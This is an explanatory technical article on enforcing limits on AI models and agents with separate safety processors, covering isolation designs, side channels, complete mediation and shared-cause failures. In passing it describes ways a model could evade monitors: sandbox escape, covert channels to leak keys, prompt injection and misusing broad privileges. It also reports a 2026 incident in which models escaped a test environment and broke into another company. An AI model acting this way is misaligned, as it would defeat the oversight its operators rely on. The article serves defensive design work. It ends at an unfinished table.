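# Enforcing limits on AI behaviour with a separate processor

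## What a separate safety processor is and what it is for

A safety processor is computing hardware that checks or limits what an AI system does, and that the AI system cannot change. It can be one core of a chip, a whole chip or a separate box. The main model, which is the AI model that does the task, runs elsewhere. The safety processor enforces a rule, meaning a limit on behaviour that a machine can evaluate by comparing a number, searching a list or testing whether a condition is true. "No faster than half a metre per second while anything is within two metres" is a rule in this sense, but "drive carefully" is not.

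In a mobile warehouse robot, for example, the main model uses camera images to request a speed, such as two metres per second. The safety processor reads a distance sensor, applies the rule, and then passes the request to the motors, lowers the speed or stops the wheels. Another example is a software agent, a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and reach other computers. When the agent requests a connection to a network address, the safety processor checks the address against a list of permitted ones and opens or refuses the connection.

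The robot's rule needs a measurement of the world, so a dirty sensor can make a good rule give the wrong answer. The agent's rule needs only the request, but the checker can infer very little from the address about what the agent will do once the connection is open.

A safety processor checks a request before it is carried out, and it can refuse one request while the rest of the work continues. This differs somewhat from the "AI kill switch" of recent American legislative proposals. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes kill switches as a way to shut down processes quickly once people believe they are contributing to harm, and notes that refineries and chemical plants have long had automatic systems of this kind. A kill switch is used only after a person or a system has noticed a problem. The same hardware could do both jobs.

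### The reference monitor

The underlying idea emerged in computer security in 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972) concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that most systems of the day gave some protection against accidents, but hardly any could withstand a user deliberately trying to break in. A large part of the problem was size, because an operating system had 100,000 instructions or more and nobody could check all of them. So much of that code ran with full privilege that a mistake almost anywhere could give an attacker control of the machine.

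Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, other programs or devices against what the program's user is allowed to do. He set three requirements for any working version.

- It must be tamper-proof. Anderson counted alteration by hand as well as alteration by a program.
- It must always be invoked, for every program, including the operating system itself.
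- It must be small enough that analysis and tests can show it to be correct.

The requirements conflict, because each further kind of action the monitor has to cover adds code, and more code is harder to check. Anderson claimed only that the monitor confines programs while they run. Other parts of the system decide who may do what, so even a flawless monitor will enforce a bad list of permissions.

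Designers of agent systems have adopted the three requirements almost unchanged. *Kairos* (2026), a design that routes every outside effect of an agent through a few fixed channels, applies them to its trusted computing base, the set of parts that must all work correctly for the limit to hold. These parts are the isolation layer around the agent, the monitor and the host computer. The agent and its model are outside the set, and the design treats both as untrusted. It does assume that the agent has no other channel to the outside, and that the company supplying the model does not collude with an attacker.

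### Four threats

Anderson's distinction between accidents and attacks is still useful for classifying what a safety processor must guard against, but an AI system requires finer categories.

The most common problem to plan for is plain model error. For example, the robot's model might mistake a reflection for open floor and request full speed. Nobody is trying to get past the limit, so even a check that is easy to bypass will probably catch the mistake, as long as it does not rely on the image the model misread.

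Outsiders can also manipulate the model through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this with an old weakness of computers, which keep code and data in the same memory and can end up executing an attacker's data. Operating systems guard against this by marking areas of memory as not executable. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data mixed together as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Filters for suspicious text help, but the paper does not consider them a robust boundary and recommends policy checks outside the model as well.

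A model can also act against its own limits with no outsider involved, and without deliberately plotting to. NVIDIA, the chip maker, describes agents straying from their tasks after meeting a blocked action, a bug or a missing tool, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) compare such a model to a company insider. It already holds real permissions and runs in the same software as many of the constraints on it. Classical access control assumes an accountable human behind every process, but they argue that this assumption no longer holds when an honest user launches an agent whose aims may diverge from the user's.

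Running the limit on a separate processor does not stop the operator from removing it. A warehouse manager who finds that a speed limit reduces deliveries by twenty a day can have it switched off, because the manager has the key to the processor's cabinet. A safeguard against this has to give someone else part of the control, or at least let outsiders see that the limit has been removed.

### Where a limit can live

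Designers can place a limit close to the main model or far from it, and moving it farther away changes what an attacker, or the model itself, would have to defeat.

A limit is closest to the model when it is in the trained weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. Developers train models to refuse some requests and to act cautiously, but this training creates no separate barrier. To get past the limit, an outsider only needs to find an input that the training did not prepare the model for. A model disposed to break the limit has nothing to defeat, because the limit and the disposition are parts of the same set of numbers. Ma and colleagues put alignment training in the same class as filters on input and output, and say that both rely on trusting the model to comply.

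A filter in the same program is slightly further from the model. For the robot, it might be a single line of code that cuts any speed above the maximum. For the agent, it is often a second, smaller model that inspects each output. The attacker now needs an output that the filter misjudges, or a way to make the program skip the filter. If the agent is allowed to edit files and run commands on its own machine, it may also be able to change the filter's code and settings. Filters can also fail more slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developers who use a monitor's output as a training signal risk degrading the monitor, presumably because training then rewards whatever the monitor misses.

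The operating system is the first place that offers real isolation, because its kernel, the part that runs with full privilege and handles access to files, networks and devices, keeps ordinary programs out of its own memory. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts a gateway for agents' tool calls in the kernel and cites Anderson's requirements in support. To get past the gateway, an attacker needs a flaw in the kernel, a carelessly granted permission, or a path that the gateway does not cover. The gateway mediated 43 of the 59 paths counted, and the paper discloses six system-call paths that the gateway did not yet check.

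Some designs fall between the operating system and separate hardware. *Airlock* (2026) proposes running the agent and its supervisor in two confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose memory the processor shields from each other and from the host. In *Kairos*, an attacker who takes over the host also controls the monitor. Taking over the host's operating system is not enough in *Airlock*, where the attacker needs a flaw in the hardware isolation, the underlying firmware, or the small interface between the agent and its supervisor.

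A separate core runs the check on circuits that never execute the main model's code. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) sketches a machine that does this to contain hostile models. An attacker can then target only the messages between the cores and whatever the cores still share, which can be a lot on a single chip.

A separate chip has its own memory and firmware, though it often sits in the same cabinet as the host computer and draws on the same power supply. A model that has taken over the entire host still has to break the chip's firmware, through either the traffic the chip inspects or the chip's update mechanism, or find a way out that bypasses the chip.

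The most separated option is a device with its own power and, where it needs them, its own sensors. For the robot, this is a safety controller on the wires between the main computer and the motors, and for the agent, it is a firewall elsewhere in the building. An attacker can still target the port technicians use to administer the device, the sensors, or the people with access. If the attacker is a model that writes persuasive messages, the people may well be the most vulnerable of these.

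Moving a check further from the model leaves it with less information, a drawback that enthusiasts for hardware tend to overlook. A filter beside the model can read the agent's whole plan, while a firewall receives only an address and some encrypted bytes. *Kairos* treats this as an advantage, since its monitor needs to detect only that an effect is on its way out, not whether a tool call or a script caused it. That is enough to enforce a rule about addresses, but it doesn't help with a rule about purposes. Moving the check outward doesn't solve the insider problem either. Ma and colleagues point out that an agent needs broad privileges to be useful and could misuse those same privileges.

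### What separation buys

The most obvious benefit is that the main model cannot edit the rule that limits it. Current agents execute commands, start processes and modify files on the machines they run on. A rule on the same machine is safe from them only if every permission is set correctly and the software that enforces them has no exploitable flaw. If the main model's processor has no connection to the memory that holds the rule, the model's skill at finding such flaws matters much less. The model could still find a way to evade the rule without changing it.

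Another reason to use a separate processor, and probably the more important one for the robot, is to protect against faults. A main computer can overheat, run out of memory, or freeze while the motors keep turning at the last speed it requested. A filter in the same program freezes too. A safety processor with its own clock can detect that requests have stopped arriving and stop the wheels. Separation doesn't guarantee this protection. If both processors share a power supply, a failure of that supply disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

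The checker should be small for the reason Anderson gave. Comparing a requested speed with a maximum takes a few lines of code, and an engineer can establish what those lines do for every possible input. Nobody can do this for a large neural network. If a team uses a second neural network as the checker, the hardware is still separate, but nobody can verify the checker.

A limit enforced by a separate processor also stays in place when the model changes. Developers often replace and retrain language models, and each new version can behave differently, so a limit in the weights needs new training and tests every time. The robot's speed rule can stay the same as long as the new model acts through the same channels. If an operator gives the new version a robotic arm, the speed rule does not cover it.

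### The case for hardware, and what exists today

Richard Ho, head of hardware at OpenAI, argued publicly for moving safety into hardware at the AI Infra Summit, an industry conference in California, in September 2025. Safety "has to be built into the hardware", he said, according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. He complained that much safety work happens in software and assumes that the hardware is secure, that it will behave correctly, and that someone can pull the plug. He did not claim that pulling the plug was already impossible. But he called the models "really devious", as TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reported, and said that as a hardware engineer he wanted to make sure it could be done.

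He asked for real-time kill switches in the systems that coordinate AI clusters, and for sensors in the silicon to detect abnormal patterns of computing and memory use. He also wanted secure enclaves (protected areas inside processors) and trusted execution paths that would enforce alignment policies on the chip. Only the enclaves and execution paths come close to a safety processor, but they would sit inside the same processors that run the AI workload. The kill switches and sensors would react to problems only after they had started. Neither outlet reported a detailed design or any case of a model defeating a hardware control, so the speech is best read as a statement of concern from someone in a position to act on it.

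It is hard to tell whether OpenAI has acted on this. The company presented its first chip, the Jalapeño accelerator, in June 2026. *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses speed, power and cost, and quotes Ho on how efficiently the chip would run the company's workloads, but mentions no safety features. The chip could still have some, since a launch announcement need not list every feature.

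Events in 2026 strengthened this worry. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported OpenAI's disclosure in July that two of its models had left a locked-down test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. NVIDIA later cited reports of agents escaping test environments as a motive for its own safety products. Such incidents show that software sandboxes can fail to contain current models. It is unclear whether separate hardware would have stopped the agents, because a safety processor would have let them through if its rules permitted the same connections.

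The limits in everyday use on language models are mostly software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes monitoring and intervention methods as nearly universal among frontier systems, with varying rigour, and treats hardware-enabled mechanisms as a research topic. In July 2026, Ma and colleagues cited a survey that found hardware enforcement mechanisms were still largely policy proposals. They designed circuits that slow an AI chip down on command and tested them in a simulator. *Airlock* and *Guillotine* are also proposals.

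The nearest thing to a commercial safety processor for agents is NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on 28 September 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). It includes OpenShell, open-source software that is available now. *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) explains that OpenShell runs each agent in an isolated environment and permits nothing by default. The platform's other part, Sentry, is a monitor that runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a networking chip with its own processor cores. The agents run on different processors. In one of NVIDIA's system designs, the BlueField chip sits on the path between an agent and its model, so Sentry can inspect the traffic without relying on what the agent reports. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, from the German trade site Hardwareluxx, adds that NVIDIA intends Sentry to keep working even if an agent leaves its sandbox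 or compromises the host.

It is debatable how far Sentry counts as deployed. It is part of a reference design, a blueprint for customers to build from, and it needs supported hardware. The chief executive of Scale AI says his firm is using the design to build systems for business and government customers. The claim that Sentry contains threats "in milliseconds" comes from its maker, NVIDIA, which repeated it in a technical post in October. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent everything unwanted, and notes that much depends on how the operator configures it. Customers can also add specialised AI models to spot unusual behaviour. This may catch more, but the monitor is then no longer the small, checkable one that Anderson wanted. NVIDIA supplies both the processors that run the agents and the one that monitors them, so a flaw common to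 its products could weaken both at once.

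## Keeping the safety processor apart from the model's hardware

A safety processor can share more than a supplier with the main model's processor. Two cores on one chip usually share some memory, the wiring between them, a clock and a power supply. Even two chips in separate boxes may run firmware from the same company.

| Shared part | What it lets through |
|---|---|
| Cache (fast memory that keeps copies of recent data) | Leaks, because either processor can infer from its own access times what the other has used. Delay, because one can push out the other's data. |
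| Main memory | Tampering, if the mechanism that keeps the two areas apart has a flaw or someone sets it up wrongly. |
| Bus or on-chip network | Delay when one side floods it with traffic, and leaks through the timing of that delay. |
| Clock | Joint failure. If the clock stops, so does the timer that should have noticed. |
| Power supply | Joint failure, errors in both processors when the voltage dips, and leaks through changes in power use. |
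| Die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) | Heat, manufacturing defects and physical damage that reach both. |
| Firmware supplier | The same programming flaw in both, or one bad update that reaches both. |

For the warehouse robot, delay is probably the most serious risk. If traffic from the main model delays the distance readings by half a second, a robot moving at two metres per second travels a metre before the safety processor reacts. A leak would do little harm, because the speed rule is not secret. For the software agent, a half-second delay hardly matters, but a leak could be serious, because the safety processor may hold passwords or signing keys that would let the agent bypass it.

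Designers often accept shared hardware because a second set takes up room and power. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which deals with autonomous machines that rely on neural networks, notes that multiple platforms with redundant parts do not suit systems with strict limits on size, weight and power. The usual solution is a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual machines, so that the neural network can run in one and trusted control code in another. This avoids a second computer, but both virtual machines can still depend on every part in the table, and the trusted computing base now includes the hypervisor.

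### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended flow of information through timing, power use or shared hardware. *Lord of the Ring(s)* (2021) distinguishes this from a covert channel, where the sender sends the information on purpose. A model could use a side channel to learn a key that the safety processor holds, or a covert channel to pass data to an accomplice elsewhere on the machine without making a request that the safety processor would check.

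Many side channels exploit the traces that a running program leaves in the caches and in the branch predictor, the circuit that predicts which instruction comes next. A second program on the same core runs slightly faster or slower depending on those traces, and it can use the difference to infer something about the first. Transient execution makes this worse. Fast processors start on instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them, and discard the results if it doesn't. The discarded instructions can read data that the program had no right to read, and their traces stay in the cache. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks of this kind, became public in 2018.

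Other channels arise when programs compete for the same hardware. Two programs that use the same wire or memory controller at the same moment slow each other down, which leaves nothing behind for a cleaning routine to erase. The software that manages a machine can also observe which parts of memory a program touches, because it allocates that memory. Power use and electromagnetic emissions also vary with the work a chip is doing.

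Giving the safety processor its own cores removes most of the leftover state it would otherwise share with the model, because branch predictors and the fastest caches usually belong to a single core. Hertogh's master's thesis, *Hypervisor Isolation* (2022), cites an analysis in which 10 of 14 covert channels were local to one core, and 19 of 20 transient-execution attacks used such a channel. These counts cover only known attacks, so we can't infer from them how many unknown ones would work between cores.

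Hertogh also built a version of this for KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, by adding or changing about a thousand lines of code. Most of the hypervisor then ran on different cores from the virtual machines. Some of it had to stay on the virtual machines' cores, because the AMD processor in the test could start a virtual machine only from the core that would run it, and returned control to the hypervisor on that same core. The thesis puts the remaining attack surface at 297 of 11,944 functions, or 2.5%. This percentage somewhat understates the attack surface, because the total includes all 9,831 functions of QEMU, a program that emulates devices, whether or not the test used them. Of the kernel functions that ran in the test, 14% stayed on the virtual machine's core.

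The separation also reduced performance. A web server on the prototype handled 4.9% fewer requests than on a normal system with one core, and 49% fewer than on one with two. The second comparison is fairer for this prototype because it used two physical cores to run one virtual core. In rare cases, the prototype also crashed programs, and Hertogh could not find out why.

Dedicated cores do much less to prevent competition for the wiring between them. *Lord of the Ring(s)* demonstrated a leak between cores over the ring interconnect, which joins the cores, the outer cache and the graphics unit on many Intel processors. The leak survived two standard defences, dividing the cache and preventing the two programs from sharing memory. *Volcano* (2021) found a similar leak in the mesh wiring of Intel's server chips. It cites the designers of an earlier defence, who called themselves "powerless"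 against this kind of leak because the hardware offered no way to divide a bus between programs. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey, describes memory buses, links to plug-in cards, on-chip networks and the memory of graphics processors shared by several customers as routes for both leaks and disruption.

A leak still matters only if there is something worth leaking, and a covert channel works only if something can receive the signal. A safety processor that runs one fixed program is a poor receiver. A second model on a neighbouring core would be a much better one, so an operator running several agents on a machine has to isolate them from each other as well as from the safety processor.

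### Guillotine's cores and memory

Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine to contain a hostile model that probes its sandbox for a way out. On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor and the virtual machines take turns on the same cores, and each can detect traces the other leaves behind. Guillotine gives the hypervisor its own cores.

The design divides the processor cores into hypervisor cores and model cores. Hypervisor software runs only on the hypervisor cores. After start-up, the model cores run only the model's code.

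In Guillotine, the model cores and the hypervisor cores each have their own caches and main memory. An ordinary processor protects the hypervisor's memory with tables that list the addresses each virtual machine may use, and a mistake in a table can give a virtual machine access to that memory. Guillotine's protection does not depend on such tables because no wire connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The model cores can also omit some of the circuits that normally support virtual machines, which makes them simpler to build.

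The hypervisor cores manage the model cores through another set of wires, the control buses. Model cores have no access to these buses, so commands travel only from hypervisor cores to model cores, although a hypervisor core can read information back.

A hypervisor core can use the control buses to freeze a model core, then read and change its registers, the small stores that hold the values an instruction is using. A private bus also gives it access to the halted core's main memory. The hypervisor core can set a watchpoint on a piece of code or a memory location, let the model core run a single instruction, resume it fully or cut its power. It can also wipe the model core's caches and predictors, in case the model has hidden information there for later use.

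For the software agent, this would allow the hypervisor to stop everything just before a suspicious connection and examine the machine's memory. It would then have to interpret an enormous number of values without help from the hardware. Mickens and colleagues leave the judgement to a misbehaviour detector, which they treat as a black box and include in the trusted computing base. The detector might be far more complicated than the hardware that supports it.

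The last part of the design is meant to stop a model from injecting executable code to improve itself. Before a processor runs an instruction, its memory management unit checks whether the instruction lies in a page (a block of memory) that is allowed to contain executable code. A hypervisor core can fix the permitted pages in advance, so that the model can neither create new ones nor write to the existing ones. The authors compare this to protections that Apple uses for its operating system, and expect it to add little overhead because the circuit only has to compare addresses with a lower and an upper limit.

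The lock applies only to machine code. A Python script written by an agent is text, and an interpreter already in memory can run it without a new code page. A model's weights are also data. The paper mentions protecting the pages that hold weights when it compares Guillotine with earlier work, but it describes the lock as covering only executable pages.

Graphics processors, which do most of the computing for a large model, are another difficulty. Guillotine treats them as outside devices that the model cores can reach only through a hypervisor core. The paper describes powers to freeze, inspect and lock the model cores and their memory, but not the inside of a graphics processor.

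The model cores and hypervisor cores still share one area of memory, described in the next section, through which they exchange requests. A model core can also interrupt a hypervisor core to signal a request, and a hardware filter limits the rate of these interrupts so that they cannot overwhelm the hypervisor. The paper does not specify separate clocks or power supplies.

Guillotine is a design paper that reports no chip, simulation or measurement, so it gives no basis for estimating how much silicon the second memory system would need or how much a model would slow down. The authors do concede that running a model this way would cost more.

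### Locking ordinary cores in place

Part of Guillotine's design works on existing chips. In *Core slicing*, Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023) set out to rent parts of one cloud computer to customers who trust neither each other nor the provider. They objected to confidential virtual machines, which *Airlock* uses, because these still take turns on a core with software that may be hostile. *Airlock* lets the host schedule those turns and does not claim to close every timing and covert channel.

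In core slicing, each customer gets whole cores, a fixed stretch of memory and dedicated connections to devices. The separation depends on lockable filter registers, which hold the list of addresses a core may use. A short trusted program fills in the list when the core starts and then locks it. After that, even fully privileged software on that core cannot change the list. The lock opens only when the core resets, and only a trusted program on a separate management core can trigger a reset.

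The same mechanism could confine an AI model. The cores running the model would receive a list of the memory they may use, which would leave out the safety processor's memory. Unlike in Guillotine, the wires to that memory would still be there, but the mechanism only compares an address with a few limits, so it is simple enough to check thoroughly.

Zhou and colleagues built two prototypes. The secure one used a small board with a RISC-V processor, which has four application cores and a weaker core for management. The board could not reset cores individually, so the prototype had to fix the division at start-up and keep it until the whole board restarted. The board also lacked the hardware to divide devices between customers. The other prototype ran on Intel processors, had no security, and served only to measure speed.

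Programs on the RISC-V board ran as fast as on an undivided machine. On the Intel machine, two demanding workloads lost 10% and 12% of their performance inside an ordinary virtual machine, and core slicing avoided that loss. The trusted software had 4,826 lines of code. In a separate estimate for a very small processor, the filter registers added 3% to the circuitry and the resets added another 1.7%.

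The researchers also gave one customer a neighbour that constantly filled the shared cache, and one program slowed by almost half. After they divided the cache, no program slowed by more than 5%, and they attributed the remaining slowdown to competition for the memory controller. A cloud customer would hardly notice 5%, but for a safety processor the measurement shows that one side can still affect the other's timing after the cores, caches and memory ranges have been divided.

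The safety processor and the model's hardware still share the power supply, the memory chips and the memory bus. Some transient-execution leaks also cross between cores, though Zhou and colleagues expect these to be easier for chip makers to fix.

AMD runs the checks for its confidential virtual machines in firmware on a dedicated security processor. That firmware had already had serious vulnerabilities by 2023, which is a reason not to trust a processor merely because it is separate.

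### A monitor that depends on reports

Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2017), in *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring*, addressed a separate checker's lack of information for firmware. They wanted to monitor System Management Mode, in which Intel-compatible processors run firmware that is invisible to the operating system and more privileged than it. A monitor on the same processor would have nowhere safer to run, so they put it on a second processor, an ARM Cortex-A5. This is a small core of the type AMD used for its own security processor. The monitor was about 1,300 lines of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

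The main processor sends reports to the monitor through a hardware queue. It can add messages but cannot remove or alter them, and the monitor reads them in order. A modified compiler inserts the reporting instructions into the firmware. The firmware reports each function's return address when the function starts and again when it ends. If the two addresses differ, something has diverted the program. The monitor also checks certain calls against a list of permitted targets, and checks two registers whose values should never change after start-up.

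Chevalier and colleagues tested this in simulation. They recreated four attacks based on published firmware flaws, and the monitor detected all four without false alarms. The reports added less than 150 microseconds to each firmware routine. Users may notice a slowdown above that limit.

The monitor detects an attack only after it has happened. One routine took about 52 microseconds to run, and the co-processor needed about 230 microseconds to process the messages. The researchers put the delay before detection at under a millisecond. The warehouse robot travels two millimetres in that time, which is harmless, but an agent could have sent a password across the network. The design suits firmware because the researchers mainly wanted to restore a clean state after an attack. A safety processor that has to prevent an action must hold it back until the check is complete.

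The monitor also relies on reports that can be trusted only if the firmware is genuine at start-up and protected from changes afterwards. The monitor could instead read the main processor's memory from outside, but attackers have misled such monitors by changing how the processor maps its addresses.

A further problem with applying the method to an AI model is that a neural network, unlike firmware, has no list of legitimate paths that the compiler can work out in advance. The network performs much the same arithmetic whether its answer is harmless or not. The method would be better suited to the conventional software around a model, such as the code that carries out an agent's tool calls.

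### A safety layer stacked on the chip

Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025), in *3D Guard-Layer*, propose placing the safety processor close to the model's hardware, as a second layer of silicon stacked on the AI chip of a device such as a car, drone or medical instrument. Short vertical connections would give the layer detailed readings of activity, heat and power in each part of the chip below. The layer would run shadow models, which process the same inputs as the main model, look for anomalies and can take over if the main model seems compromised. It would also keep working when the network fails.

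Nobody has built this either, and the paper offers only estimates. Only one arrangement needs extra connections through the silicon, and these would take up at most 0.47% of the area on the chips considered. Manufacturing cost would rise by 3.75% for the more expensive systems and by nearly 60% for the cheapest. The paper does not test how many attacks the layer would catch.

The two layers would be physically linked, so an overheating chip would warm the layer above it, and a power fault could reach both. The authors claim that the vertical power grid would protect against deliberate voltage disturbances, but they did not test this. The layer's hardware monitoring relies mainly on sensors in the chip it monitors. Some versions would help by giving the shadow models redundant outside sensors. But the shadow models also learn over time and receive information about new attacks from the cloud,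 so the checker would be large, changeable and open to the network.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also proposes using a separate chip to observe the AI's work. This Guarantee Processor would sit beside an AI accelerator, inside an enclosure that protects against physical tampering, and in one version it would have direct access to the accelerator's data path. Its main purpose is to let developers prove how they use their computing power. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for research on an even more isolated device that would store a model's weights and do all the model's computing behind a minimal interface. This device, which is also only a proposal, would isolate the model instead of the processor that checks it, mainly to prevent theft.

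### When both fail together

Suppose that the robot's main computer fails to slow down for a person once in every 1,000 times that it should, and that the safety processor fails to step in once in every 1,000 times that the robot needs it. The robot hits someone only if both fail on the same occasion. If the failures are independent, the chances multiply:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both. Those alone produce

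5% × 1/1,000 = 50 in a million.

The other 95% of failures are still independent, and coincide with a chance of

(95% × 1/1,000)² = about 0.9 in a million.

Both fail together about 51 times in a million. A small shared cause makes this about fifty times as frequent as it would be if their failures were independent.

Making the processors more reliable helps less than one might expect. If both became ten times more reliable and the share of failures with a common cause stayed at 5%, both would fail about 5 times in a million, whereas independent processors would fail together once in 100 million. Adding a third processor to the original two would leave the figure at about 50 in a million if the same cause also disabled the third. Keeping the original two and reducing the share from 5% to 1% would lower it to 11 in a million. Buying a second power supply may therefore be more useful than buying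 a second safety processor.

The 5% is an assumption for this example. The true share is hard to measure because, at 51 in a million, a team would see one joint failure in about 20,000 demands and could test for months without seeing any. The calculation also assumes that failures happen by chance, but an attacker who finds a flaw common to both processors can use it every time.

An AI system can have many such causes:

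- One power supply or cooling system serves both processors.
- An update service installs a faulty version on both during the same night.
- Both rely on one sensor, so a dirty lens misleads the model and the check on it.
- Two suppliers have built the same third-party code into their firmware. Chevalier and colleagues describe such code as typical, and say that it makes flaws harder to manage.
- One administrator's password opens both.
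- The checker is itself a language model with similar training, and misreads the same text in the same way.
- The written requirement is wrong, and both teams follow it faithfully.

An operator can deal with some of these easily, for instance by waiting a few days between updating one processor and updating the other. A shared hardware designer is harder to avoid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that hardware security research often assumes the manufacturer is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy designer adds challenges that may be solvable. Buying the safety processor from another company reduces the risk, unless both companies license the same core design. For example, the security processors that AMD and Apple put in their chips both used cores from Arm.

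## Making every action pass through the safety processor

However well a safety processor is isolated, it can only limit actions that pass through it. If a second cable connects the warehouse robot's computer directly to its motors, commands sent along that cable bypass the speed rule. Complete mediation means that no action reaches the world without passing the check. Anderson required this of the reference monitor in 1972, and Saltzer and Schroeder named it three years later, according to *Governed MCP*.

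Complete mediation is hard to prove. Engineers can test whether the check catches requests on known paths, but they cannot use such tests to rule out a path nobody has thought of. Designers can remove as many paths as possible so that the few left are easy to guard, as in Guillotine, or list every path in an existing system and put a check on each, as in Governed MCP.

### Gates and observers

A gate holds an action back until the check is complete. An observer receives a copy of the request, or measures the action's effect, while the action goes ahead. It can raise an alarm or stop later actions, but it can't prevent the action that triggered the alarm.

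An observer may be enough if it reacts before much harm occurs, or if someone can repair the harm afterwards. It can therefore be enough for limiting the robot's speed, but not for preventing the software agent from sending out a password.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can either block a software agent's actions or only observe them. A rule in ActPlane can block an operation before it happens, kill the program that has just carried it out, or merely notify the agent. The researchers had a language model turn 607 instructions from real software projects into such rules. Of the resulting clauses, 66% only notified the agent, 29% blocked the operation and 5% killed the program. This is sensible, because many of the instructions were reminders about good working habits, but it means that a system able to block actions may mostly just observe them.

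*Airlock* divides its record-keeping in a similar way. Every file access and network connection must first pass a policy check. The system then sends a record to a remote ledger, where existing entries are never changed. A new encrypted web connection waits until the ledger has confirmed the record, because a connection can't be undone. A file access goes ahead at once, and its record follows within a few seconds. The wait was 259 milliseconds per connection, or 3.8 seconds for an average task, while recording file accesses took 0.07 seconds per task.

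Checking every action can also slow the system down. In *Governed MCP*, the simple checks on a tool call take about 11 microseconds, but a further check by a language model takes about 358 milliseconds and handles one call at a time. The gateway can therefore approve fewer than three calls per second across all agents. An operator who finds this too slow will be tempted to exempt some calls, and each exemption gives agents a new way to avoid the check.

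### One request through Guillotine's ports

In Guillotine, a model reaches every device through a port, a channel the hypervisor grants for one device. Mickens and colleagues intend ports to cover networks, storage, graphics processors and industrial machinery. Suppose the software agent runs on Guillotine's model cores and needs to send data to a web address.

1. The agent's code writes the details of the request into an area of memory that the model cores and the hypervisor cores share.
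2. The code then writes to the memory address that belongs to the network port. This sends an interrupt, a signal that makes a processor pause its current work, to a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core reads the request and compares it with the rules.
4. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself.
5. The hypervisor core puts the reply in the shared memory and interrupts the model core, which can then read it.

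The model core can directly access only its own memory and the other model cores, not the network card, so a model that takes over all the software on its side gains no new route to the outside. All the data passes through the hypervisor cores, which can also record or change it.

If the model could alter a request in shared memory after the hypervisor core had approved it but before the core acted on it, the core could carry out an action it had never checked. The usual defence is for the core to copy the request into private memory, then check the copy and act only on that. Mickens and colleagues do not discuss this problem. *Governed MCP* leaves a version of it open, because the gateway checks a file's name, and when several programs run at once, that name may lead to a different file by the time the tool opens it.

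Guillotine filters interrupts in hardware, much as an iPhone does in front of its security processor. This prevents livelock, in which a core spends all its time answering interrupts. A model that floods its ports will then mostly delay its own requests. This is fine for the agent, but on a robot the delayed requests might include a command to brake, so braking should not depend on the model's commands getting through.

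Guillotine also forbids SR-IOV, a standard that cloud computers use for speed. SR-IOV lets one network card appear as several, so that each virtual machine can operate its own share of the card with no software in between. The hypervisor therefore cannot examine the requests.

The ban on direct access probably costs most with graphics processors (GPUs). As Mickens and colleagues explain, ordinary processor cores send GPUs their work, move data in and out of their memory and manage their caches. In Guillotine, all of this has to go through a port. A made-up example gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose that a model sends 500 instructions to the GPU for each word it produces, and that the detour through the hypervisor core adds 10 microseconds to each:

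500 × 10 microseconds = 5 milliseconds per word.

A model that needed 20 milliseconds per word would now need 25 and run a fifth slower. The 10-microsecond delay is realistic, since *Airlock* reports about that for a signal and its reply between two virtual machines. The other figures are assumptions. If the software bundled all 500 instructions into one request, the delay would almost disappear, but the hypervisor core would have to examine the whole bundle at once.

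These requests also contain little information the hypervisor core could use, because a model's arithmetic looks much the same for harmless and harmful answers. The check is more useful at the network port, where a request has a destination the core can check.

### Airlock's two exits

*Airlock* avoids the GPU problem by confining the agent instead of the model. In the tests, only the agent program and its tools ran in the confined virtual machine. The agent reached the language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, over the internet, so a question to the model was just another network connection. This makes the design much more practical than Guillotine, but it does not contain a model on the computers where the model runs.

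The agent's virtual machine has two exits, one for network traffic and one for files, and the supervisor's virtual machine handles both. When the agent requests a connection, the supervisor compares the destination and the type of web request with the user's policy, opens the connection itself and passes the data along. When the agent requests a file, the supervisor's virtual machine checks the path against a list. These checks apply to every program in the agent's virtual machine, including its operating system, so an agent that takes over the whole virtual machine still has only those two exits.

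The agent also never receives real passwords. It holds fake ones, and the supervisor replaces them with the real ones in requests to approved addresses. If an agent found another way onto the network, it would have no real passwords to use there. This is a sensible precaution for any system that claims complete mediation, because it limits the damage if the claim is wrong.

*Airlock* treats the agent, its operating system and the host computer as hostile. It trusts the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine. The prototype adds about 12,600 lines of code, few enough for a team to review. But the supervisor's virtual machine also runs a Linux kernel with many millions of lines, so the trusted computing base is far larger than Anderson wanted.

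The researchers could not buy a processor with the Arm security features that the design needs, so they imitated these features in software on a small development board. They ran 12 tasks six times each, first with the agent and supervisor in one virtual machine and then with *Airlock*.

| Measurement | One virtual machine | *Airlock* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
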